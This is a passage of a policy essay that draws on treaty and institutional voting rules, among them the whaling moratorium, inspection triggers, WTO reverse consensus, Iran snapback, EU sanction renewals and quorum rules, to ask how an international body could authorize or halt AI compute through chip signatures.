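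A limited exception can win a three-quarters majority. The whaling quota for Greenland, where people hunt whales for food, passed by 46 votes to 11, with the support of the United States and the European Union countries, according to the Animal Welfare Institute. Members of a compute body who could not agree to restart everything might agree to restart hospitals' AI systems, provided the chips could run those systems while blocking others.

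### Leaving after losing

Japan's 2018 plan would have let the Commission adopt measures by simple majority, Courthouse News reported. After losing the vote, Japan suggested it might reconsider its membership, and in December it announced it would leave. Under the treaty, a member can withdraw on 30 June if it gives notice by 1 January. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, but stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

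Countries may accept majority rule only if they can leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organizations created between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more often in those that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that require unanimity. They argue that weak states want the right to leave as insurance against being outvoted. For compute, the whaling treaty's notice period of about six months would be dangerously short if a country could train a powerful model soon after leaving. To address this, MIRI's drafts would require a departing country to give up or disable its larger groups of chips first, but a country angry enough to leave might not cooperate.

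Japan also had less to lose than the leading AI countries would. Commercial whaling was a small industry by 1982, yet the moratorium didn't take effect for more than three years, and one of the Commission's most important members left over it. A halt to AI compute would hurt some of the largest companies in the world within days.

### Inspections that need a vote to stop, or a vote to start

Two arms-control treaties from the 1990s let a member demand a short-notice inspection of another country, but they have opposite defaults if members cannot agree. Under one, which uses what negotiators called a "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it. The other uses a "green light" rule, which requires the council's approval before an inspection can go ahead.

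The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a red-light rule for challenge inspections, meaning that an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. The council has 12 hours after receiving a request to do this. Three-quarters of all its members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The state that requested the inspection and the state to be inspected take no part in the decision. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has a green-light rule, meaning that an inspection needs the council's approval. Its council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to vote in favor.

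| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Votes required | 31 to stop an inspection | 30 to start one |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| If the council splits evenly or cannot meet | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Members who can prevent an inspection | 31, by voting against it | 22, by refusing or staying away |
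| Inspections so far | None | None, because the treaty is not in force |

If a third of each council wants an inspection, a third opposes it and a third abstains to avoid offending anyone, the inspection goes ahead under the chemical treaty and fails under the nuclear one. Governments with no stake in a dispute often prefer to avoid it, so the default decides more cases than one might expect from thresholds as close as 30 and 31 votes. The 12-hour deadline adds to this effect, since few governments could consult their experts and instruct a diplomat in that time.

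China wanted a two-thirds majority, which would have been 34 votes, and the United States wanted inspections to be easier to approve. They settled on 30, halfway between 34 and a simple majority of 26. Nitzan and Paroush's formula requires an estimate of how often members would be wrong, which the negotiators did not try to make.

The test ban treaty has a more inventive rule for inspections that have already begun. Approving an inspection takes 30 votes on the 51-member council. Inspectors must send the council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all members, 26, votes within 72 hours to end it. If a compute body adopted the same numbers for a halt, 30 members could stop the chips and 26 could restart them. The two thresholds add up to 56, four more than the 52 at which members' current opinions alone would decide, so the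 chips would stay as they were, running or halted, whenever between 26 and 29 members favoured a halt. This bias towards the current state is fairly small, and much smaller than the whaling treaty's.

### Why nobody has used them

No government requested a challenge inspection in the first quarter-century of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any of 193 states could have demanded one, and blocking it would have required 31 council members to agree within hours. The unilateralist's curse would lead one to expect that a power any single member can use would be used too often.

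The likely reasons are political. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal intelligence to support it. The accused can retaliate with its own request. Inspectors might find nothing, which would help a guilty government claim to be innocent. The treaty allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their access to the site, and the host can protect sensitive equipment and rooms from them. The council can consider charging the accuser for an abusive request, though cost has probably not deterred the richer states.

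Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have preferred other methods to challenge inspections, even in serious cases. After chemical attacks in Syria, they relied on fact-finding missions. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the treaty organization's staff identify those responsible. The vote needed a two-thirds majority, and it showed that many members would act together when no single government would use its power to start a challenge inspection.

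Members of a compute body might show the same reluctance. If any member could trigger a halt, but had to do it openly and take the blame for a false alarm, the power might go unused when it was needed. The comparison is imperfect because a member that lets a renewal lapse does not have to accuse anyone and could blame a technical problem. But it would also stop its own chips, which is a further reason to hesitate, while a government that requests an inspection loses almost nothing. An unused power may still deter cheating, although nobody can tell how much from the absence of requests.

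A red-light rule does not guarantee access either. In 1998 the United States Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention with a law that authorized the President to refuse an inspection if it might threaten national security, which the treaty does not allow. If a compute treaty depended on inspectors entering data centres, its most powerful members could pass similar laws to keep them out, but such a law would not affect a chip that had stopped for lack of a signature.

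The test ban treaty's 30-vote rule has never been used, because the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. Any one of the 44 can therefore keep the treaty from taking effect. The whaling convention needed only six ratifications, five of them from named countries, and took effect in under two years. If a compute treaty required ratification by every country with large data centres, any one of them could prevent its governing body from ever voting. Without that requirement, the body might have no authority over the chips that matter most.

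### Rulings that stand unless everyone rejects them

The WTO has an even stronger default. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts writes a report, which the members adopt automatically unless they decide by consensus not to. Under this rule, known as reverse consensus, even the country that won the case would have to agree to reject the report, and members have never rejected one this way.

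Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), adopting a dispute panel's report required consensus, so the losing country could block it. GATT panels ruled against the European Community's banana import rules in 1993 and 1994, and the Community blocked both reports. Latin American exporters and the United States then brought a new case under the WTO, whose members adopted the rulings against Europe in 1997. The parties, the subject and much of the argument were similar, but under WTO rules a report is adopted unless there is a consensus to reject it.

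A compute body could use reverse consensus for halts recommended by a technical panel. If the panel reported that a danger was real, the chips would stop unless every member agreed to overrule it, so any one member could keep the halt in force. This would avoid two problems discussed earlier, because a single pessimistic government could not start a halt without the panel, and a government with large data centres could not block one alone. The main drawback is that most of the power would pass to the panel, so members would probably fight over who sat on it. If its experts all relied on the same misleading test result, the members would have no practical way to correct them.

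Governments have found other ways to resist WTO rulings. Europe changed its banana rules slowly, and in 1999 the WTO authorized the United States to retaliate against $191 million of trade a year. The parties did not formally end the dispute until 2012. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019, so a losing country can now block a ruling by appealing it. Such delays are tolerable in trade disputes because the harm is mostly financial and tends to fall on a few industries. With a dangerous AI system, there might not be time for a fifteen-year dispute, or even for the year or more that a panel usually takes.

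Reverse consensus was also easier to accept at the WTO because a ruling requires one country to change one policy, and that country can refuse if it is willing to face retaliation. Every WTO member also expects to win some cases and lose others. The United States could not expect the same from compute halts, since it would lose the most from every global halt.

### No veto for violators

On 14 June 1946, less than a year after the first atomic bomb test, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all nuclear activities that could threaten world security. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and Baruch insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn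 agreements".

The Soviet Union saw its Security Council veto as its main protection in the UN, where the United States could usually count on a majority. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that governments first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then arrange enforcement afterward. He also rejected any weakening of the veto. In December the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. When the Security Council voted on the Commission's work in 1948, the Soviet Union used its veto.

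Some Americans had doubted the demand from the start. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, thought the provisions on punishment added nothing and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union refuse. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule. The earlier version had relied on warning. If a country seized the nuclear plants on its territory, everyone would know and have time to respond before it had a bomb.

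The two sides were closer on daily operations than the speeches suggested. In December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that the veto would not apply to a control commission's routine work, such as inspections, but the Soviet Union still insisted on keeping it for punishments. That compromise would be difficult to copy with chips that need regular signatures, because the same act could be both routine work and a punishment. If a body declined to renew one country's authorization at its weekly review, it would also be shutting down that country's data centres. Buterin's scheme would avoid this problem because it does not allow signatures to be withheld from one state alone.

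Some of the disagreement was about who would take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspection and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building them. A compute treaty would raise the same problem if one country had to install locks on its chips before the rest did, although governments could agree to switch on all the locks at the same time.

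The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch's speech. The earlier American plan could depend on months of warning because mines, reactors and enrichment plants were large and slow to build. Data centres are also large, but a country that already had the chips could begin a forbidden training run the day it decided to break the agreement.

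## What happened where authority expired unless renewed

The whaling moratorium has lasted because it has no end date and its opponents have never had enough votes to lift it. Permission to run AI chips would expire every week or month unless renewed, so its supporters would need enough votes each time. The UN Security Council and the European Union have put expiry dates on sanctions, humanitarian aid and a weedkiller. These cases give some idea of what governments do when they disagree and a deadline is approaching.

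### Iran's thirty days

In 2015 Iran agreed with six other governments and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The negotiators needed a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke its promises, even though any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. Just Security, an online law journal, calls their solution, known as snapback, "a process that cannot be blocked".

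The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* required members to vote on continuing sanctions relief for Iran, not on ending it. Any state in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. Unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief, six earlier sanctions resolutions would come back into force. If nobody proposed such a resolution in the first ten days, the Council's president had to propose one. The complaining state could stop the process by reporting that the problem was solved.

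A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto. Any one permanent member could end Iran's sanctions relief by vetoing a resolution to continue it. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) calls this a "reverse veto". Seven members without vetoes could also end the relief by withholding their votes. The relief was like an authorization for AI chips that expires unless renewed, except that it came up for renewal only after a complaint.

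The power to complain was also about to expire, because the whole resolution would end on 18 October 2025. A complaint made later than mid-September would not take effect in time. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on 28 August. They cited a stockpile of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit, according to *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. The three countries had offered to extend the deal if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

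The deadline led to more diplomacy but no settlement. On 9 September Iran signed an agreement on inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agreement set no dates, and nobody could have checked that Iran was carrying it out before the 30 days ended. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). China and Russia then proposed a six-month extension, which failed a week later by the same count (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*).

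The sanctions relief received only four of the nine votes required to continue it, so no veto was needed to end it. The default still decided the outcome, because a motion to restore sanctions would have had just enough votes to pass from the nine members who opposed the relief, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

### Sanctions that only some governments recognize

After the second vote, Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia, China and Iran say that the complaint was void and that the resolution therefore expired in October, ending the old sanctions for good. According to Sedehi, they argue that the three European governments negotiated in bad faith and skipped the deal's dispute procedure, which can take 50 days. They also argue that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves, partly by going along with American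 sanctions after the United States left it in 2018.

The argument about procedure is awkward for the Europeans. They started the dispute procedure against Iran in 2020, but the commission that should have considered the case never met. However, the resolution only "encourages" the parties to use that procedure, and Britain maintains that a notification is enough. The argument that the Europeans lost their rights by breaking the deal is probably weaker, since the International Court of Justice has generally been reluctant to accept such reasoning.

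The number of governments on each side may have mattered more than the legal arguments. In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger snapback. All but one of the other 14 Council members told the Council's president that the attempt was illegal, and the president took no further action, according to PBS's *UN Security Council rejects US call for sanctions against Iran*. In 2025 most members accepted the complaint, and the website of the Council's Iran sanctions committee now lists the sanctions as restored. The supposedly automatic rule therefore worked only when enough governments agreed that it had been triggered properly.

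A chip without a valid signature would stop whether or not governments agreed. But if a treaty let one member's complaint end authorization, whoever controlled the signing keys would still have to decide whether the complaint was valid.

After the sanctions returned, other default rules favoured Russia and China. The sanctions committee adopts a proposal only if no Council member objects within ten days, and even its agenda requires consensus. China and Russia apparently opposed updates to the sanctions list and rejected candidates for the panel of experts that assists the committee, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Their opponents could outvote them only on procedural questions, where vetoes do not apply. In March 2026 the Council voted 11 to two, with two abstentions, to go ahead with a meeting on the committee's work.

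The dispute also kept the Council from agreeing on chairs for its committees. By August the delay had lasted eight months, the longest such delay in the Council's history, according to a statement by current and incoming members reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026).

The committee has no fixed term, but its panel of experts does (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). On 17 September 2026, nine days before the panel's mandate was due to end, Russia and China vetoed an extension that had 11 votes, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The United States then pushed for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).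 There was a precedent in 2024, when 11 countries set up their own monitoring team for North Korea after Russia vetoed the renewal of a similar panel.

The return of UN sanctions on Iran through snapback did not restore inspectors' access. Britain's ambassador said in September 2026 that Iran had not let inspectors into its nuclear sites since June 2025, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Israel and the United States attacked Iran that month and again in 2026, so the sanctions are hardly the only reason. But Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the nuclear deal. A country that lost its chip authorization might likewise stop admitting inspectors to its data centres.

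### Aid into Syria

In July 2014 the Security Council authorized the UN to bring aid through four border crossings into areas outside the Syrian government's control, without that government's consent. The permission would expire unless the Council kept renewing it. Russia and China considered the arrangement a violation of Syria's sovereignty.

For several years the deadlines produced agreements, but by 2020 only one of the four crossings was left, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border. From 2019 onward, nearly every renewal came only after rival drafts, vetoes or failed votes, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023). A Russian veto had become a normal step in the bargaining, after which both sides wrote new drafts and eventually reached a deal.

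In 2023, Security Council members did not agree to renew the permission for cross-border aid to Syria, which was due to expire on 10 July. Brazil and Switzerland, which were drafting the renewal, first proposed 12 months and then nine, while Russia wanted six. On the last day, the United Arab Emirates passed on a suggestion from Russia and Syria for six months, plus another three if Syria consented in writing. Brazil and Switzerland left it out of the draft because they thought most members would find it unacceptable.

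The Council voted the next day. The nine-month draft got 13 votes, but Russia vetoed it. Russia's own six-month draft got two votes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*. Russia had warned that the aid mechanism could shut down if its draft failed, and this time it did not return to the negotiations.

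One reason may be that a lapse had become easier for Russia to defend. After the earthquakes of February 2023, Syria had opened two smaller crossings from Turkey, and Russia's representative cited them as proof that aid could arrive without the Council's permission. But Bab al-Hawa was much more important, having carried about 85% of aid deliveries since 2014, according to UN News.

Two days after the vote, Syria offered to let the UN use Bab al-Hawa for six months, on conditions that the UN thought would compromise its independence. The crossing stayed closed for a month, while 2.7 million people relied on stockpiles and the smaller crossings, according to The Irish Times' *Syria and UN agree deal on humanitarian aid for jihadi-held region* (2023). In August the two sides reached a deal, and the UN announced that Syria's consent gave it a lawful basis to continue, DW reported. Aid could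 resume, but only with the permission of the government that the original arrangement was meant to bypass.

### One government and €210 billion

The European Union's main economic sanctions on Russia, which date from 2014, last six months at a time. Renewing them requires unanimity among the 27 member states, so they end if one government votes against renewal. A state can abstain without blocking the decision. By the end of 2025 the EU had renewed the sanctions more than 20 times.

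Some governments used the deadlines to bargain. In January 2025 Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, threatened to let the sanctions lapse in a dispute over the end of Russian gas deliveries through Ukraine. Hungary gave way a few days before the deadline, after the European Commission issued a statement on energy security. In March it held up the renewal of separate sanctions on individuals until the EU agreed to take several people off the list.

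The sanctions also froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, most of it at Euroclear, a Belgian financial company. A single refusal to renew the sanctions could have let Russia reclaim the money. This was a particular problem in late 2025, when EU leaders were considering using the assets to finance a loan to Ukraine.

On 12 December 2025 the EU removed the risk by using a different legal power. Article 122 of one of its treaties allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Hungary and Slovakia, with about 3% of the population between them, were outvoted. The money now stays immobilized without renewal, broadly until Russia has ended the war and paid compensation and the EU's economy is no longer at serious risk. Releasing it now takes a majority decision, whereas before, one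 government could have released it by refusing to renew the sanctions.

Hungary called the move illegal, since sanctions are foreign policy and normally require unanimity. In early 2026 Russia's central bank asked the EU's General Court to annul the new rule. The change covered only the central bank's assets, so single governments kept their leverage over the remaining sanctions and any new ones. In February 2026 Hungary held up a new sanctions package and a €90 billion loan to Ukraine because of a dispute over oil deliveries.

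### A weedkiller whose approval never quite expires

EU approval of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, was due to end on 15 December 2023. The Commission proposed to renew it for ten years. Member states could accept or reject the proposal by qualified majority, but neither side won one in two rounds of voting. In the final vote in November, 17 countries voted in favour, but they had only about 42% of the EU's population. Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against, and seven countries abstained, including France, Germany and Italy.

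In such a deadlock, EU law allows the Commission to adopt its own proposal, and on 28 November it renewed the approval until December 2033. Although the approval had an expiry date, in practice the deadlock left the Commission to decide whether it would lapse.

The states had also failed to agree in 2016, and the Commission extended the approval by about 18 months. In 2017 a qualified majority accepted a five-year renewal after Germany changed its vote. In 2022 the states deadlocked again, and the Commission added a year. The states reached a decision at only one of four deadlines, but the approval never lapsed. The arrangement suited governments that did not want to offend either farmers or environmentalists, because they could abstain and let the Commission take the blame.

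### Who gained from the deadline

The table shows how few members could defeat each renewal and what happened when the deadline came.

| What needed renewal | Smallest group that could defeat renewal | Default if renewal failed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's sanctions relief, 2025 | 1 permanent member, or any 7 members, after a complaint | Sanctions return | Most Council members treat sanctions as restored; Russia and China do not |
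| Iran expert panel, 2026 | 1 permanent member, or any 7 members | Panel ends | Renewal vetoed; United States sought a substitute |
| Aid into Syria, 2023 | 1 permanent member, or any 7 members | UN loses its permission | Crossing closed for a month, then reopened with Syria's consent |
| EU economic sanctions on Russia | 1 government | Sanctions end | Renewed every time to the end of 2025; central bank assets moved to majority rule |
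| Glyphosate, 2023 | 4 states with over 35% of the population | Approval ends, unless the Commission renews it | Commission renewed it |

Automatic expiry helps members that can accept it and have enough votes to block renewal. Russia could accept an end to the Syrian aid permission, and later to the expert panel. France, Britain and the United States could accept the end of Iran's sanctions relief. Hungary, by contrast, repeatedly threatened to let EU sanctions lapse but accepted renewal each time. It may have wanted concessions rather than a lapse.

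Deadlines led to decisions, but they also let members demand concessions in exchange for renewal, often at the same meeting. The Syrian renewals before 2023 kept aid moving for nine years, but Russia obtained concessions in the process. This roughly matches the bargaining models of harsh defaults. However, a threat to let authority lapse also gives the other members a reason to look for a way around the vote.

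Whether supporters of renewal found a substitute depended on whether another rule or authority was available. The EU had an emergency power that required fewer votes, and for glyphosate it had the Commission. The UN could ask for Syria's consent but had to negotiate over Syria's conditions. Supporters of the Iran panel had no substitute ready, so they had to start building one outside the usual committee.

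These cases are well known because members fought over them, so they are not typical of renewals. The Security Council extends many peacekeeping mandates with little public attention. A reader who relied on these cases alone would probably overestimate how often renewals fail and underestimate how often members approve them out of habit.

### A weekly deadline for most AI compute

A body that controlled most of the world's AI chips and had to renew its authority every seven days would face deadlines far more often than the EU does, and a lapse would do more immediate damage than the end of an expert panel. Negotiators circulated the first draft of the 2023 Syria resolution 11 days before the deadline and still ran out of time. Ministers could not negotiate a new agreement on AI every week, so they would probably give officials a standing instruction to sign unless told otherwise, and in ordinary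 weeks members would probably renew without much thought.

Such an instruction would have much the same drawback as the automatic licence renewals discussed earlier, since a government unsure about the danger would keep signing. But a government that became alarmed could withhold its own signature without winning a vote.

The EU's long record of renewals does not show that weekly signing would be reliable. If each renewal independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be 82%, so the EU's record would be unsurprising. But a body that renewed every week would have a 41% chance of at least one failure in a year. Governments might be more careful, though, if a failure stopped most AI services.

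Users would also press for longer authorizations. When the UN and Syria made their six-month deal, the International Rescue Committee (2023), an aid organization, warned that such a short term made it difficult to hire staff and buy supplies. France had made a similar argument for renewing aid a year at a time. Companies running hospital systems or payment networks on AI chips would have a stronger case. Members tired of signing every week might gladly agree, even though a halt would then take longer.

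If members let authorization lapse during a political quarrel, most governments would want the chips back on almost at once. They could not switch to another treaty article, as the EU did, because the chips would still need a valid signature to run. They would need a spare key, a manufacturer willing to install firmware that skips the check, or hardware without the lock. Governments that foresaw this would probably demand one of these before joining, and whoever controlled it could also cancel a justified halt.

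A limited version of the extensions that Aarne and Petrie propose might work better. A majority could extend the existing authorization once, for a few days, after which the normal threshold would apply again. This would give members time to settle a quarrel or correct a mistake, and less reason to install a secret bypass. The treaty would have to forbid repeated extensions, or they could become a regular way of avoiding a decision, as a temporary extension did in the EU with glyphosate.

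A rule modelled on snapback could address unthinking renewal. Officials would sign automatically until a member formally complained of a danger. The signatures would then stop after a short period unless enough members voted to keep the chips running. Members would have to vote only when one of them saw a reason to.

Any member could misuse the power to complain, but the Iran deal offers some reassurance, because governments tried to trigger snapback only twice in ten years. The comparison is limited, since snapback could succeed only once and the complaining governments knew it might destroy the deal, whereas a compute body might receive complaints every month. Thirty days would also be far too long to wait if an AI system were already causing harm.

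The treaty would also have to state exactly who could complain and whether anyone could reject a complaint. Resolution 2231 named the United States among the participants in the Iran deal, but in 2020 most of the Council refused to treat it as a participant.

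## Quorums, absence and boycott

The governments that ended Iran's sanctions relief and the permission for Syrian aid had to attend a meeting and refuse their support. If a body requires a quorum, members may be able to get the same result by staying away.

A quorum is meant to keep a few members from deciding for everyone, but it also lets any large enough group block a decision by staying away.

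### Attendance, yes votes and majorities of all members

An attendance quorum is the minimum number of members who must be present. A treaty can instead require a minimum number of yes votes, however many members attend, which researchers call an approval quorum. For example, a rule requiring a majority of all members in a body of 15 means that a decision needs eight yes votes.

The table applies the rules to a 15-member body.

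| Rule for passing a motion | 9 for, 6 against | 9 for, 6 opponents stay away | 6 for, 3 against, 6 away | 6 for, 4 against, 5 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 members present, more yes than no votes | Passes | No valid vote | No valid vote | Passes |
| At least 6 yes votes, more yes than no votes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Majority of all members (8 yes votes) | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

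In the last two columns, the motion has six supporters. Under an attendance quorum, it fails when three opponents attend and passes when four do, because the fourth opponent completes the quorum. Under the other two rules, an extra no vote never helps a motion pass.

In a 15-member body with a two-thirds quorum, six absentees can block any vote. This keeps the chips running if a halt needs a motion, and shuts them off if running them needs a renewal. With full attendance and a simple majority, defeating either motion would take eight no votes. Nine supporters are too few for a quorum, so a motion is safe from a boycott only if it has at least ten, or two-thirds of the body.

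In a body of n members with a quorum of q, any n − q + 1 members can prevent a quorum by staying away. They gain nothing from this if the quorum is no larger than the number of yes votes a motion needs at full attendance, because supporters with enough votes to pass the motion can then form a quorum by themselves. A body of 15 that decides by simple majority should therefore have a quorum of at most eight. A quorum of ten does no harm if decisions need a two-thirds majority.

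The size of the quorum matters only if members vote at a meeting, since a chip that counts signatures treats absence and refusal alike.

### The Soviet boycott of 1950

A boycott can also backfire. In January 1950 the Soviet Union stopped attending the UN Security Council because the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat. When North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June, no Soviet delegate was there to cast a veto. The Council told North Korea to withdraw, and two days later it recommended that UN members help the South. In July it asked them to put their forces under American command.

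The resolution of 27 June got seven votes, the minimum needed in the Council, which then had 11 members. The Soviet Union returned on 1 August, when its turn to preside began, and could veto further resolutions. It argued that the earlier ones were void because the UN Charter required the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, and an absent member had not concurred. The other governments treated absence like abstention, which by then did not count as a veto.

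The Soviet boycott of the UN Security Council failed because the Council required a minimum number of yes votes but had no separate attendance quorum. By staying away, the Soviet Union gave up its veto without stopping the other members from reaching that minimum.

If chips needed the signature of every major state, a boycott would have the opposite effect, because a missing signature would work as a veto. For votes at meetings, a treaty would have to specify whether an absent veto holder blocks the decision or forfeits its veto. If absence blocks the decision, a government could let authorization lapse just by recalling its ambassador. If absence forfeits the veto, the other states could halt a country's chips while it was boycotting the body over something unrelated, as the Soviet Union was.

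### Seats that nobody fills

Someone who controls appointments can also break a quorum by leaving seats empty. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, has seven seats and needs three members for each appeal. WTO members fill the seats by consensus, so one government can block every appointment. The United States did so, arguing that the body had exceeded its powers. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, so the body could no longer hear new appeals.

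In November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed starting to fill the vacant seats on the WTO's Appellate Body. The United States blocked the proposal, which failed for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves instead. The WTO had protected its rulings with reverse consensus but let a single member block appointments. A compute body that used a technical panel in the same way would need to protect appointments to the panel as well as its findings.

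The board of the Export-Import Bank of the United States, a government bank that finances American exports, has five voting seats and needs three members present to do business. It had no quorum from 20 July 2015 until 8 May 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank of the United States* (2019). During that time staff could still approve small deals, but with few exceptions nobody could approve long-term ones above $10 million. By the end, almost $40 billion in deals was awaiting board approval, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported.

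Congress had renewed the US Export-Import Bank's charter in December 2015, so a majority wanted it to operate. But Republican senators who regarded its lending as "crony capitalism" declined to confirm anyone to the board, according to projectfinance.law's *US Export-Import Bank resurfaces*. Although they lacked the votes to close the bank, they kept it from making its largest loans for nearly four years.

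The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between American employers and workers, also has five seats and a quorum of three. In late 2007, expecting to lose members, it delegated its powers to a group of three. One of the three soon left, and the other two decided almost 600 cases over 27 months. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB*, in June 2010, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the two members had no authority to decide cases on their own. The board then had to reconsider many of them.

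A compute body might hand its powers to a small committee to get around a shortage of members. If a court later ruled that the committee had no authority, the body could vote again, but nobody could undo a training run that had already produced a dangerous model.

The labor board lost its quorum again in January 2025, when President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, one of its three remaining members. It went 345 days without a quorum and decided no cases during that time, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum*. The board again had only three members before the Senate confirmed two nominees in August 2026, according to Wiessner's *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* (2026). One of the two was already serving, so the board gained just one member. The Supreme Court has ended the legal protections that kept presidents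 from firing such officials at will, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026).

Missed elections could leave seats empty on an international council, even though a president could not fire a member state. Under MIRI's September 2025 draft treaty, a conference of all member states would elect five of the ten rotating members of a 15-seat Executive Council each year. If the conference failed to hold one of these elections and the outgoing members had to leave, ten members would remain. The draft sets the quorum at two-thirds "of the Executive Council", which could mean ten of the 15 seats or seven of the ten remaining members. If it means ten, one absence would then stop every vote.

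### Why opponents of a referendum stay home

Many countries and some American states count a referendum as valid only if enough people vote. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) shows how such a rule can reduce turnout. In the paper's model, one party campaigns for a reform and another for the status quo, and each spends money to get its supporters to the polls. The reform passes only if it wins a majority and turnout reaches the quorum.

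In Herrera and Mattozzi's numerical example, both parties spend the same amount if there is no quorum. Expected turnout is 50%, and the reform passes half the time. If the quorum is 40%, the status quo party does better by spending nothing and hoping that too few people vote. The reform party spends more than it would without a quorum, but expected turnout falls to 35%. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the "quorum paradox", because expected turnout would have met the quorum if there had been no quorum. They calculate that legislators should set the quorum at only 12% to get an expected turnout of 40% without causing the paradox.

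A quorum can also help the reform. At 25%, the status quo party still stays out of the campaign, but the reform party has an easier target and wins 59% of the time.

Oregon's experience fits this account. From 1997 the state required 50% turnout for local votes on property taxes. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a study of 1,117 of these measures, which found that 141 failed because turnout was too low. Half of the 141 would have passed if just enough additional people had voted to reach the quorum, even if all of them had voted no.

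*Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2014) argues that attendance quorums give opponents of change a reason to abstain. Its data cover every referendum held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries that were then in the European Union. *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2013) summarizes the study as finding that attendance quorums lowered turnout by up to 14 percentage points, while requiring a minimum number of yes votes had no effect. Countries choose their own quorum rules, so other differences between countries might explain part of the gap in turnout.

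Experiments avoid that problem. In the 2013 paper, an attendance quorum raised the likelihood that opponents of change would boycott a vote by over 40 percentage points. *What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) reports a later experiment with 216 students in Heidelberg, in groups of nine, not much smaller than a 15-member council. Each student learned whether they would earn money from "change" or from the status quo, then stated how much they would pay to vote. They also earned a small bonus for voting, to represent a sense of civic duty.

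The researchers compared a simple majority with three quorum rules. One required at least four people to vote, and another required at least three votes for change. Under the third, which they call a rejection quorum, four votes against change defeated it, even if five people voted in favour. The table shows how often the status quo would win, based on the students' choices.

| Members who prefer the status quo, out of 9 | No quorum | At least 4 must vote | At least 3 yes votes | 4 no votes defeat change |
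|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89% | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| 5 | 66% | 61% | 70% | 81% |
| 4 | 34% | 38% | 38% | 52% |
| 3 | 11% | 22% | 15% | 20% |

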